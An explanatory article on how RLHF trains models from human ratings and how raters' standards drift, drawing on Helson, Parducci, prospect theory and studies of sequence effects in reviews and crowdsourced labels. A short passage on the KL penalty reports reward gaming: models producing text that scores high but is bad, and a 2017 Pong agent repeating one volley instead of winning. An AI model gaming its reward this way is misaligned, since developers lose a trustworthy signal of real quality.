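# Preference learning from human ratings that drift through adaptation

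## How models are trained on human ratings, and what this assumes about raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that people favour. Human raters judge samples of the model's output. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a single score, and train the first model to score highly. The method suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a kind tone or a clear explanation. The finished model also depends on who the raters were and what state they were in when they judged. People judge against a standard, which psychologists call a reference point, and this standard moves with what they have recently seen and what they have grown used to. Ratings drift when the standard moves in one direction, so that the same outputs earn steadily higher or lower marks.

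*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form. The researchers showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots or Atari games and asked which clip was better. They taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which they had no scoring rule, using 900 such answers that they gave themselves in under an hour.

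### From judgments to a trained model

OpenAI later applied the method to general-purpose language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these examples. They then applied RLHF to the resulting model.

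First, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked four to nine outputs from best to worst. Each ranking yielded from six pairwise comparisons, for four outputs, to 36, for nine.

Next came the reward model. The researchers took a language model, removed the final layer that turns its calculations into words, and had it output a number instead. They then adjusted it until, pair by pair, the output that the contractor preferred tended to get the higher number. The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

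P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a rater picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%. With no gap the chance is 50%, with a gap of 2 it is 88%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the odds of one beating the other. Training reduces a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B, and the more surprising choice changes the scores more.

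This formula depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores so that example answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

In the last step no person takes part. The language model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 in the case of InstructGPT, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nathan Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, writes the goal as

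maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities for pieces of text differ from the old model's. The developer chooses β. The smaller β is, the more the new model can differ from the old one to increase its reward.

The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only for the sort of output that raters saw, and a model trained to score well can start producing text that scores high but is bad. A similar problem appeared in the 2017 experiments. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the beginning of training, the program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. With the penalty and reasonably fresh judgments, the method works well. Raters preferred the outputs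 of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

### Ratings, comparisons and the people who give them

A rater can give an output an absolute rating, which is a score for that output by itself, say 4 out of 5, or make a comparison by picking the better of two outputs for the same prompt. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because they found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Lambert reports that the common practice is to train on rankings and keep ratings as supplementary information. InstructGPT's raters, for example, ranked outputs and also gave each one a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality.

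Pairwise comparisons and separate ratings overlap. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale on which raters recorded how strongly they preferred one reply to the other, then reduced each answer to a win or loss. UltraFeedback instead built pairs from separate ratings by matching the highest-rated output with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

Drift can affect absolute ratings much more than comparisons. For an absolute rating, the rater has to remember the standard, whereas in a comparison the other output provides at least part of it. A rater who has become stricter overall may give both outputs a point less and still prefer the same one. But comparisons don't protect against changes in what the rater values. A rater who has come to care less about jokes and more about brevity may now prefer the other output.

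Who is judging also matters. Paid raters work from instructions. OpenAI screened its contractors with a test, wrote detailed guidance for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. These raters had not written most of the prompts, so they had to guess what the customer wanted. Paid raters also see many outputs in a short time. Each contractor in the 2017 study compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task. According to Lambert, a small contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of later ones, while everyone settles on what counts as good work.

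Unlike paid raters, users who rate an assistant's replies ask their own questions, get no explanation of what a thumbs-up should mean, and may vote again the next day or never. Some products, including ChatGPT, occasionally show two replies and ask the user to choose, but a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is more common, which is an absolute rating with only two values. Some applications use these votes for training, and others only to evaluate models. Paid raters see many replies over a few weeks, while regular users see fewer at a time but can use the same assistant for years, so there is no strong reason to expect the two groups to drift alike.

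### What human ratings still do in 2026

Post-training, the stages of training that follow a model's first pass through a huge body of text, now includes more than InstructGPT's recipe. Much of the reward comes from automatic checks, such as running tests on a piece of code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on such rewards, or on rewards graded against a written rubric, "now a standard stage of post-training". NVIDIA used one such stage for a model it released in June, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the tasks included chat and safety as well as mathematics and code.

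AI judges now make some of the comparisons that human raters used to make, in large part because they cost less. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that a human-labelled example costs roughly $1.30, while a machine-generated, machine-judged one costs one to two cents. They trained three small open models on each kind of data. At equal cost, human data never gave better results. On helpfulness, it overtook the synthetic data only at a budget of $13,000, and then for only two of the three models; on summarisation, it never caught up. An AI judge also decided which models did better, which might seem to bias the results, but on a sample of 50 comparisons per task it agreed with two human checkers about as often as they agreed with each other.

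NVIDIA trained an AI judge for its Nemotron 3 Super model on human preference data: the HelpSteer3 dataset, votes from the public comparison site Arena, and newly collected judgments. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that this judge supplied rewards throughout a long stage of mixed tasks and again in a final stage that used only RLHF. The human ratings therefore reach the model indirectly, along with any drift they contain. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, holds that human feedback "continues to play a central role in post-training" and adds that most preference datasets capture only short-term preferences. Companies still pay for human judgments. Lambert notes in a course lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, that Arena's revenue from them reached a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026. The exact mix of human and AI judgments behind the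 leading models is not public.

### One fixed preference, plus noise

The score r in the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the prompt and the output, not on the date, the rater's identity or what the rater read five minutes earlier. Fitting it therefore treats each label as a noisy sample of one fixed preference. The rater is assumed to have a fixed value for every output, perceive it with a little random error at each judgment, and choose the output that seems better. If that is right, the errors average out as labels accumulate, and a developer can safely pool labels from January with labels from June.

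Christiano and colleagues made the noise a bit more realistic by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This caps the predicted chance of picking the better clip at 95%. But the error rate is still constant, and the random answers favor neither clip. Drift shifts ratings in a particular direction, so collecting more labels will not average it away and will only produce a more confident estimate of a blend of old and new standards.

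In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in the standard pipeline: each person has a preference about the output, the rating task captures it, and pooling the answers recovers the truth where people disagree. They think this works tolerably well when raters share an understanding of what they are judging, hold views that persist over time, and use an interface that does not distort those views. Many tasks probably meet these conditions, especially those where one reply is plainly better. They have doubts about value-laden or unfamiliar questions, on which people may form an opinion on the spot.

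Agreement between raters, the quality check that developers most often report, does not show whether the raters' standards drifted. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but that figure compares different people over the same project. If they had all tired of the same flourish at the same pace, the figure might not have changed.

Nathan Lambert gave an early warning of this problem in the Interconnects newsletter post *The implicit dynamics of optimizing costs vs. rewards vs. preferences* (27 March 2023). He listed three effects that make preferences hard to measure. Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Operant conditioning draws people towards activities that have brought them something pleasant. Hedonic adaptation is the fading of any change in happiness back towards a baseline. He wrote that, because of these effects,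 "even a well-instructed crowd worker will shift over time". He took the list from a paper on recommender systems, *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), and offered no measurements of people rating AI outputs. The direction of the shift is also unclear from this list, since mere exposure increases liking while hedonic adaptation reduces pleasure.

Later that year, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, made the warning a criticism of the method's foundations. Reinforcement learning was developed with rewards that are fixed functions, where the same action in the same situation always earns the same amount, but "human preferences constantly drift temporally". They single out the practice of having one person label many examples in a row and then treating the labels as independent, and they ask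 how repetitive labelling changes the labeller's preferences.

### Three ways for a score to fall while the output stays the same

"Drift" covers several different events, which an example helps to distinguish. Ana starts using a chatty assistant. On day 1, it answers her question with a joke, a compliment and four friendly paragraphs, and she rates the reply 6 out of 7. On day 30, she sees the identical reply and rates it 4.

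Perhaps her use of the scale has changed, which is called scale recalibration. She has seen some excellent replies during the month and now saves her 6s for those. She still likes the chatty reply as much and finds it just as useful, but she now gives it a 4 instead of a 6. Her ratings for terse replies should have dropped too, and if she sees a chatty and a terse reply side by side, she will pick the same one as before. The remedy is to work out how far her scale has shifted, add the two points back to her ratings, and leave the assistant unchanged.

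The rating may also have dropped because the reply now feels different. The joke was charming the first time but tedious by the thirtieth. This is hedonic adaptation, and the 4 is an accurate rating of a worse experience. Adding two points would remove real evidence of how the style wears over time, and averaging the marks to 5 would misrepresent both new and regular users. The developer needs ratings from people with as much exposure as the eventual users will have, and possibly an assistant that jokes with new users and less with regular ones. If this explanation is right, Ana's terse replies should have kept their marks, and a few weeks away from the jokes might restore some of their charm.

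The third possibility is that her preference has changed lastingly. She has begun to use the assistant for her job, has found that padding makes mistakes harder to spot, and would now choose short answers that she can check, even after a long break from using it. The day-1 label was correct when she gave it but is now out of date. Converting the scale would recover a preference she no longer has, and collecting her ratings when she is fresher would not help either. The developer should give the old labels less weight, or drop them, and refit the reward model.

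In real data the three cases will often be mixed, and the fall from 6 to 4 looks the same in each. A side-by-side test against a terse reply can separate the first case from the other two. It cannot distinguish boredom from a change of mind, because Ana may now pick the terse reply in both. Distinguishing those requires asking her again after a break.

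## How people form the standard they judge against

Each time Ana rated the chatty reply, she compared it with a standard, her idea of what a good reply looks like. Psychologists have tried since the 1940s to write formulas for how people form such standards, and economists have tried since the 1970s. Their formulas differ in what goes into the standard, so they give different predictions about which ratings will drift and how far.

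### The adaptation level

Harry Helson, an American psychologist, was working in a darkroom under red light when he noticed that the end of his cigarette looked green. The red light had become his neutral point, and he saw other colours as departures from it. He went on to build a general theory of judgment around this neutral point, which he called the adaptation level:

AL = S^p × B^q × P^r, where p + q + r = 1

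S is the average of the things a person is judging now, B is the background they appear against, P is what remains of past experience, and the exponents are weights. Things above the level seem large, loud or good, things below it seem small, quiet or poor, and things at the level seem neutral.

The formula is a weighted geometric mean, which multiplies values instead of adding them. This suits the senses, which respond more to ratios than to absolute differences, and it limits the influence of extreme values. Suppose someone used to lifting weights of about 100 grams has an adaptation level of 100 grams, so a 120-gram weight feels a bit heavy. The experimenter then has them lift a 400-gram weight between trials. If the 400-gram weight counts for a quarter of the mean, the adaptation level rises to 100^0.75 × 400^0.25, or about 141 grams, and the 120-gram weight now feels light. An ordinary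 average with the same proportions would have risen to 175 grams.

For someone rating an assistant's replies, S would be the replies in today's batch and P all the replies read before. Because earlier replies count toward the standard, it lags behind any change in quality. If an assistant improves overnight, its ratings should jump and then fall back as the better replies become part of the rater's past. The theory's weak point is P, which nobody can observe directly. A researcher who chooses the weights after seeing the results can make the theory fit many patterns.

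### Range and rank

Helson's standard is a single average. Allen Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, instead describes a judgment as a compromise between where an item falls within the range of its context and how many of the other items it beats:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is the proportion of the range below the item, from 0 for the lowest item to 1 for the highest. F is the item's rank, measured as the proportion of the other items below it. The weight w is between 0 and 1 and is usually near 0.5 in experiments. It rises when the presentation draws attention to the ends of the range.

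An item of value 6 among the values 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 lies halfway between the lowest and the highest, so R is 0.5. Four of the five other items are lower, so F is 0.8. With w at 0.5, J is 0.65. If the same item appears among 2, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, R is still 0.5 because the range is the same, but only one of the five other items is lower, so F falls to 0.2 and J to 0.35. On a five-point scale, where the rating is 1 + 4J, the item gets 3.6 in the first set and 2.4 in the second.

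Helson would also have predicted a fall here, since the geometric mean rises from about 4.4 in the first set to about 6.3 in the second. The two theories make different predictions for a set such as 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, which has exactly the same geometric mean as the first set. If background and past are also equal, the adaptation level is the same, so by Helson's theory the 6 should seem just as good in both sets. According to range–frequency theory, it should seem much better in this set because it is now the best item. R and F are both 1, so the rating rises from 3.6 to 5.

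The theory also predicts the average of all the ratings in a session. Over a whole context F averages one half, whatever the items are, since ranks always spread evenly. Only the range part can move the overall average, and some algebra gives

average J = 0.5 + w × (average value − midpoint of range) / range

People should therefore be most satisfied when most of what they get is near the top of the range, with a few poor items to extend it downwards. Parducci tested this with money in 1968. On each trial, participants turned over one of three cards, all carrying the same amount, then won that amount and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won between 1 and 21 cents, mostly amounts near the top, and a second group won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly amounts near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents. The formula predicts average ratings of 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for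 the second, and the actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average as high as 4.5.

Parducci also compiled published results on the size of squares, the number of dots, the sweetness of drinks and the pleasantness of faces, ten comparisons in all. In every one, people rated an item near the middle of the range lower when high values were common, by 11% to 42% of the scale's length. On a five-point scale, that would lower the rating by 0.4 to 1.7 points with no change in the item.

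Oddly, the formula predicts that adding larger wins can lower satisfaction. Suppose the experimenter replaces half of the happier group's 21-cent wins with 30-cent wins. Everyone earns more, but the range now ends at 30, every smaller win sits lower within it, and the predicted average falls from 4.5 to 4.0. The formula also predicts that if every item improves by the same amount, and the rater's context includes only the improved items, neither R nor F changes, so the ratings don't reflect the improvement. Whether ratings reflect an improvement therefore depends largely on how much of the old context people keep in mind, which the formula doesn't specify.

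### The barking dog

*The Relativism of Absolute Judgments* (1968), Parducci's article presenting this work to a general audience, is better known for an experiment on moral judgment. Participants rated how wrong it was to poison a neighbour's dog because of its barking. They rated the poisoning as more evil if they had first judged mild misdeeds, such as stealing a towel from a hotel, than if they had first judged grave ones, such as using guns on striking workers. In *Decision contamination in the wild*, Vinson, Dale and Jones (2019) call this a striking demonstration that the contrast found with tones and line lengths extends to moral judgment.

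Birnbaum (1972), in *Morality Judgments*, later had 81 students rate 16 of Parducci's less violent misdeeds on a nine-point scale, where 9 meant "extremely evil". The dog item was rated worst, at about 8. Spreading rumours about an acquaintance's sexual habits came next at 6.7, and stealing hotel towels got less than 3. Range–frequency theory would predict a very high rating for the dog item because it is alone at the top of this list's range. Adding armed attacks on strikers would lower its position in both range and rank. But Birnbaum didn't compare a mild list with a grave one, so his data don't show how far its rating would move.

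### Gains, losses and expectations

In range–frequency theory a step up and a step down of the same size count equally. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky dropped that symmetry in prospect theory, which they published in 1979 to explain how people choose between gambles. People value an outcome, on this theory, as a gain or loss x from a reference point:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^α for losses

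In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25. A λ above 1 means that losses weigh more than equal gains, here a bit over twice as much. An α below 1 means that sensitivity to each further gain or loss falls with distance from the reference point. For example, the first unit of gain is worth 1, and the second adds only 0.84.

These numbers come from choices about money, so we shouldn't expect them to carry over exactly to opinions about text. But the shape of the value curve matters for drift. Suppose a rater's reference point rises from 5 to 7. A reply of quality 6 goes from a gain of 1 to a loss of 1, so its value drops from 1 to −2.25. A reply of quality 9 goes from a gain of 4 to a gain of 2, so its value drops only from 3.4 to 1.8. The mediocre reply loses about twice as much value as the good one. If ratings behave like this, a developer can't correct them by adding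 the same number of points to each.

The reference point can even change which of two replies a person picks. Tversky and Kahneman extended their account to choices without risk in 1991. Suppose a rater compares two replies, one scoring 6 for warmth and 4 for brevity, the other 4 for warmth and 6 for brevity. If she is used to warm, wordy replies, the first is her reference point and its value to her is zero. With the terse reply she gains 2 units of brevity, worth 1.8, but loses 2 units of warmth, worth −4.1, so she picks the warm one. A rater used to terse replies has the terse one as her reference point and picks it for the same reason. Comparing the replies side by side does not prevent this. Habit here favours the familiar style, whereas adaptation to repeated pleasure would work against it.

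Kahneman and Tversky said rather little about where the reference point comes from. It was often just what the person already had. In 2006, the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed that it is what the person recently expected to get. In a simplified form, the value of an outcome c to someone who expected r is

u(c | r) = m(c) + μ(m(c) − m(r))

where m is the worth of the thing itself and μ is a gain–loss function like the one in prospect theory. To keep the arithmetic simple, let a gain of one unit add 1 and a loss of one unit subtract 2.25. A reply worth 6 to someone who expected exactly 6 has a total value of 6. If she expected 4, the value is 8, and if she expected 8, it is 1.5. Expectations can also be uncertain, in which case the person compares the outcome with each thing she thought might happen, weighted by its probability. If she thought 4 and 8 equally likely, the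 reply is worth the average of 8 and 1.5, which is 4.75. So an unpredictable assistant would earn lower marks for a middling reply than a predictable one, even if both replies are the same and she expected the same quality on average.

This account makes two further predictions that the earlier ones don't. First, news alone can change expectations. A rater who hears that a much better model is coming, and believes she is now using it, should rate a familiar reply lower before she has seen a better one. In Helson's and Parducci's theories, she would first need some new experience, real or imagined, to judge against. Second, improvement should raise ratings even when the rater fully expects it. If replies go from 6 to 8 as she expected, gains and losses are zero before and after, but m(c) rises from 6 to 8. Range–frequency theory with a fully updated context predicts the same ratings as before.

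In *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility* (2026), the extra weight of losses varies with the spread of possible outcomes, so the effective penalty for a loss shrinks as the range widens. This is an assumption of the model rather than a measurement, but it can be tested. If it holds, people working down a list of choices between a safe option and a risky one should switch at a different point when the spread of outcomes changes.

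### When context attracts and when it repels

Most of these examples show contrast, in which an item looks worse when the items around it are good. Context can also cause assimilation, in which good surrounding items make an item look better. To explain drift, we need to know which effect to expect, and researchers have found several conditions that influence which one occurs.

The standard people judge against depends partly on what they take the context to be. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Herbert Bless argued in 1992 that a judgment requires two mental pictures, one of the thing being judged and one of the standard. Information included in the picture of the thing moves the judgment toward that information, while information included in the standard moves the judgment away from it. In one of their studies, people who had just thought about a politician caught up in a scandal trusted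 politicians in general less, because their picture of politicians now included him, but trusted other individual politicians more. He couldn't be part of the picture of a different person, so he became the standard, and the others seemed more trustworthy by comparison.

The same logic may apply to an AI model. A brilliant answer could lead a user to rate the assistant as a whole higher in a survey, but make them less likely to give a thumbs-up to the ordinary answer that comes next. This is a guess from the theory, and Schwarz and Bless did not measure it.

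The effect of context also depends on how far it is from the item being judged. In experiments from 1983, Paul Herr, Steven Sherman and Russell Fazio found that a moderate context tended to pull judgments towards itself, while an extreme one tended to push them away. A reply that is slightly better than usual may therefore raise the ratings of the replies around it, while a much better one may lower them.

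Ratings also depend on whether people see items together or one after another. In a 1987 study of photographs, people rated an unattractive face as more attractive when it appeared next to an attractive one, and as less attractive when it came after one. The attractive face's rating didn't drop when the two appeared together. Showing items as a set seems to encourage people to blend them. Birnbaum, reviewing experiments in which people rated the separate parts of a set, likewise notes that systematic shifts in the ratings are usually towards the other parts. Raters who see two replies side by side and mark each one may therefore give marks that are too close together, even if their choice of the better reply is sound.

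The direction of the bias also depends on the task. Vinson and colleagues explain that when people have to identify exactly how loud a tone or how long a line is, their errors lean towards the previous item, but when they sort the same items into categories such as small, medium and large, their answers lean away from it. Star ratings and seven-point scales look more like sorting, so contrast is more likely when a rater marks one reply after another.

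Finally, contrast can be stronger in one direction than the other. *Reluctance to Downplay* reports that people readily condemn a severe misdeed more than a mild one when they judge the mild one first, but distinguish between the two much less, and often not at all, when they judge the severe one first. To test whether outrage at the severe act was carrying over to the mild one, a form of assimilation, the researchers presented both acts at once, and the asymmetry remained. They think people avoid seeming to excuse wrongdoing. Consistent with this, observers' opinions of a judge's moral character showed the same asymmetry.

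This complicates the barking dog result, because a rater who has just judged violence against strikers should be reluctant to judge the dog's poisoner leniently. The two findings can both be right, since Parducci compared different groups' ratings of one act, while the newer work compares the same person's ratings of two acts. But the newer finding does suggest that contrast in moral ratings is weaker when a milder act follows a worse one, and perhaps that raters who have just flagged a dangerous AI output will hesitate to call the next one harmless.

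### Does the experience change, or only the use of the scale?

The fall from 3.6 to 2.4 raises the same doubt as Ana's lower mark, and we can't resolve it by showing that range–frequency theory fits the ratings well. In Parducci's formula, J is an inner judgment, and the mark a person writes down is a simple conversion of it. Parducci takes the marks to express what people actually felt.

There are good reasons to doubt that Parducci's participants changed their opinion of the poisoner. *How to show that a cruel prank is worse than a war crime* takes its title from the absurd result that labelled scales can produce when people judge different things in different contexts. Hardly anyone believes that a prank is worse than a war crime, but the meaning of words like "very bad" depends on what is being compared, just as a dog can be big for a pet and small for a mammal. On this view, the participants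 may have thought exactly the same of the poisoner and only needed to leave room on the scale for worse acts, such as shooting strikers.

Birnbaum shows how easily ratings change with the scale's labels. His first experiment reserved the last point of the scale for "seriously wrong". In the second, he moved that label down to 7 and made 9 "extremely evil", and students used the severe end less. The way they combined two misdeeds into one verdict kept the same form. The second experiment also used different pairs of misdeeds, so the comparison isn't clean, but it looks very much like students changed how they used the scale and not their underlying judgments.

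The money experiment is open to the same objection. Parducci saw no reason to think that people who had tried both sets of winnings would choose the one they rated as more satisfying. He replied that pleasure and choice are separate, and that people are bad at choosing what will please them. In a computer game he built to explore this, players regularly got worse with practice. Getting something better than ever before rewarded them at once, but later made everything else less satisfying. His answer is coherent but does little to meet the objection, because the evidence for the pleasure is still the ratings.

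Better evidence must come from studies that don't use a rating scale, such as Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara's 2009 study of choices about human lives. In the British Academy Review (2010), Olivola explains their theory that people have no built-in sense of how bad 100 deaths are, so they compare the number with death tolls they remember. Under this theory, the number's rank among those tolls determines how shocking it is. Small disasters are far more common than large ones, so going from 10 deaths to 20 passes many remembered tolls, while going from 1,000 to 1,010 passes almost none. This would explain why the extra ten deaths seem trivial in the second case.

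The theory predicts that people's choices depend on which disasters they remember. Suppose people must choose between losing 50 lives for certain and a 50% chance of losing 100. Someone remembers ten disasters, of which eight killed fewer than 50 people, one killed between 50 and 100, and one killed more. For them, a loss of 50 has a shock value of 0.8 and a loss of 100 has 0.9. The gamble has an expected shock of only 0.45, so it looks much better than the certain loss. Someone else remembers one disaster below 50 deaths, eight between 50 and 100, and one above. For them, the certain loss has a shock value of 0.1 and the gamble still has 0.45, so the certain loss looks better.

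Olivola and Sagara changed which death tolls their participants saw. People who had seen more small disasters were more willing to gamble with lives, and people who had seen more large ones were less willing. Vinson and colleagues point out that because participants made choices instead of giving ratings, the result can't be an artefact of how people interpret a scale. That remained a possible criticism of the barking dog case. A survey in four countries found a similar pattern. Respondents in Japan and the United States, which experience relatively few large disasters, were less sensitive to differences between large death tolls than respondents in India and Indonesia. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because these countries differ in many other ways.

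Studies of memory and perception add some support. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reports that the way values cluster in a set biases people's later recall of them. A calorie is a fixed unit, so differences in what people mean by a number on a rating scale can't explain this bias. People are also surprisingly bad at identifying single tones or lines that they can easily tell apart in pairs. In *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment*, Stewart, Brown and Chater explain performance on this task with a model that has no long-term memory for absolute magnitudes and uses only the differences between each item and earlier ones, plus the feedback people receive. If judgment works this way, people may have no private, context-free opinion for the rating scale to distort.

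Both sides are probably right about different tasks. People do adjust how they use labelled scales, and this likely explains some of the movement in Parducci's ratings. Olivola and Sagara show that it can't be the whole explanation of context effects, although a change in how people weigh written death tolls is not quite the same as a joke no longer being funny. Their result also matters for pairwise comparisons, which would remove the problem if context affected only the scale. No set of remembered disasters could make 50 deaths seem worse than 100, but it could change how much worse 100 seemed, and that was enough to reverse a choice that involved a trade-off between the size of a loss and its probability. Raters face a similar trade-off when one reply is friendlier and the other more accurate.

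## How one judgment affects the next

Context can affect everyday ratings even when no experimenter has arranged the items. Vinson and colleagues looked for such effects in about 2.2 million Yelp reviews of local businesses and more than 4 million Amazon reviews of films and television series. They subtracted the average of the reviewer's other ratings from each star rating, then checked whether the difference depended on the reviewer's previous rating.

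On Yelp, each extra star in a reviewer's previous rating was associated with a current rating about 0.17 stars lower, so a reviewer whose last rating was five stars would give about 0.7 stars less than if it had been one star. The difference per star shrank to about 0.09 for the rating two reviews back and about 0.03 for the rating seven back. The Amazon results were similar, with the difference falling from 0.16 to 0.01. The previous rating explained at most 3% of the variation in the current one.

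The researchers interpret this as contrast, and hope that a method from Mozer and colleagues for removing sequence effects could one day correct such ratings. They also mention that the explanation may be that people choose their next restaurant more carefully after a terrible meal, but the subtraction is a bigger problem.

### How subtraction can imitate contrast

Suppose a reviewer has written only two reviews, with unrelated ratings of 5 and 2. The average of her "other ratings" is then just the other rating. If the 5 came first, the remainder for the second review is 2 − 5 = −3, and if the 2 came first, it is +3. The higher previous rating goes with the lower remainder, although neither rating influenced the other. For a reviewer with n unrelated ratings, the previous rating makes up one part in n − 1 of the average, and the expected slope is

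slope = −1 / (n − 1)

This is −1 for two reviews, −0.25 for five and about −0.01 for a hundred.

Most people on Yelp write few reviews. The counts that Vinson and colleagues report imply that roughly 200,000 to 300,000 reviewers supplied the 1.7 million pairs of consecutive ratings. A reviewer with n reviews supplies n − 1 pairs, each with an expected slope of −1/(n − 1), so the slopes add up to −1 per reviewer. Averaged over all the pairs, the slope is between about −0.12 and −0.18. Lasting differences between generous and strict reviewers would bring it closer to zero, so these figures are more of an upper limit than an estimate. Still, this artefact could account for much or possibly all of the reported −0.17. It could also explain some of the fading, because only people with at least eight reviews have a rating seven reviews back, and the artefact is smaller for them.

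Vinson and colleagues compared their result with a shuffled baseline, which had a slope of almost exactly zero. They describe the shuffle once as within each reviewer and once as across all reviews. Neither version tests for the artefact. If the shuffle mixes reviewers, the "previous" rating usually belongs to another reviewer and is not part of the average. If it stays within one reviewer, the current rating is sometimes drawn as its own "previous" rating, which raises the slope by exactly as much as the other draws lower it. The baseline is therefore zero whatever caused the original slope. A better baseline would shuffle the order of each person's reviews and then repeat the whole calculation, always using a different review as the previous one.

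Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, warn of a closely related bias, in which correcting for each decision-maker's fixed tendency can create a negative correlation between decisions when the series is short. Their main analysis uses averages that leave out the current decision and estimates the weight on each average by regression. This largely avoids the problem, whereas subtracting the average in full does not.

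In *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting*, Yang, Zhang and Zhou (2012) used a more suitable baseline and found the opposite effect in film ratings. They analysed a million ratings from MovieLens and 27,000 from the smaller site WikiLens, measuring the correlation between each user's consecutive ratings before and after shuffling that user's ratings. In the original order, more than 70% of users had a positive correlation, meaning that high ratings tended to follow high ones. In the shuffled order, fewer than half did. This pattern looks like assimilation, and it remained after they subtracted each film's average rating. But users may rate several films of a favourite genre in a row, which would also produce runs of high ratings.

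### Why the direction varies

Review sites leave the order of items to the reviewer, so it is hard to tell a biased judgment from a well-chosen restaurant. In paid labelling work, the researcher usually sets the order and may also know the right answers. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, used existing labels from such work to fit the formula

current label = b₀ + b₁ × previous label + b₂ × expert label

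If workers judge each item by itself, b₁ should be zero. A negative b₁ means a label moves away from the previous one, and a positive b₁ means it moves towards the previous one.

Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. In one, workers decided whether one sentence followed from another, and in the other, which of two events happened first. Among workers who agreed with experts at least 60% of the time, b₁, measured as a change in log-odds, was −0.17 for the sentence task and −0.57 for the event task. A worker who would choose the first answer 50% of the time after giving the second would therefore choose it about 46% of the time after giving the first in the sentence task, and 36% in the event task. The link between consecutive answers was not statistically significant in either task until the researchers excluded careless workers.

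In the third task, the link was positive. Workers scored translations from Spanish into English on a 100-point slider. When the previous translation's score was one standard deviation higher, the next score rose by 0.03 standard deviations among good workers and by 0.19 among workers who failed the quality checks. In a fourth task, rating the emotions in news headlines, the researchers found no reliable effect among good workers. Workers in that task gave six other ratings before rating the same emotion again.

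The figure of 0.03 is probably too low. Mathur and colleagues had no expert scores for the translations, so they used the average score from at least 15 good workers as the standard. Those workers had all seen the translations in the same order, so the standard already contained much of the bias. A simpler comparison found a larger effect: translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a highly rated one than after a poorly rated one. This comparison did not adjust for quality, so some of the gap may exist because better translations happened to follow highly rated ones.

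A negative link need not mean that the previous item changed how the next one looked. It could also come from the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a short run of cases should look as balanced as the whole. A worker who has just answered "yes" three times may expect a "no" before reading the next item. Chen and colleagues found negative links in three kinds of professional decision:

| Decision | Effect of the previous decision |
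|---|---|
| US judges on asylum claims | up to 3.3 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after granting it |
| Indian loan officers, in an experiment | up to 9% of decisions reversed |
| Baseball umpires | 1.5 percentage points less likely to call a strike after a strike, for the same pitch location |

The loan experiment gives the clearest evidence of these because the researchers randomised the order of the files and knew which loans had gone well. The 9% comes from officers who approved a middling share of applications and whose pay did not depend on accuracy. The effect was much weaker when accuracy was rewarded more strongly. For the judges and loan officers, the last yes or no predicted the next decision, but the strength of the last case did not improve the prediction. This suggests the gambler's fallacy rather than contrast, which should depend on how good the previous case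 was. However, the measures of case strength were imperfect, and Chen and colleagues do not rule out contrast.

One judgment can also involve both attraction and repulsion. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, Huang, He and colleagues (2018) had 25 women rate photographs of men's faces from 1 to 8, in random order. Another group had rated the faces beforehand, so the researchers could separate the previous face's attractiveness from the participant's own rating of it. Each extra point in the previous rating raised the next rating by 0.21 points. With the previous rating held constant, each extra point of attractiveness in the previous face lowered the next rating by 0.23 points.

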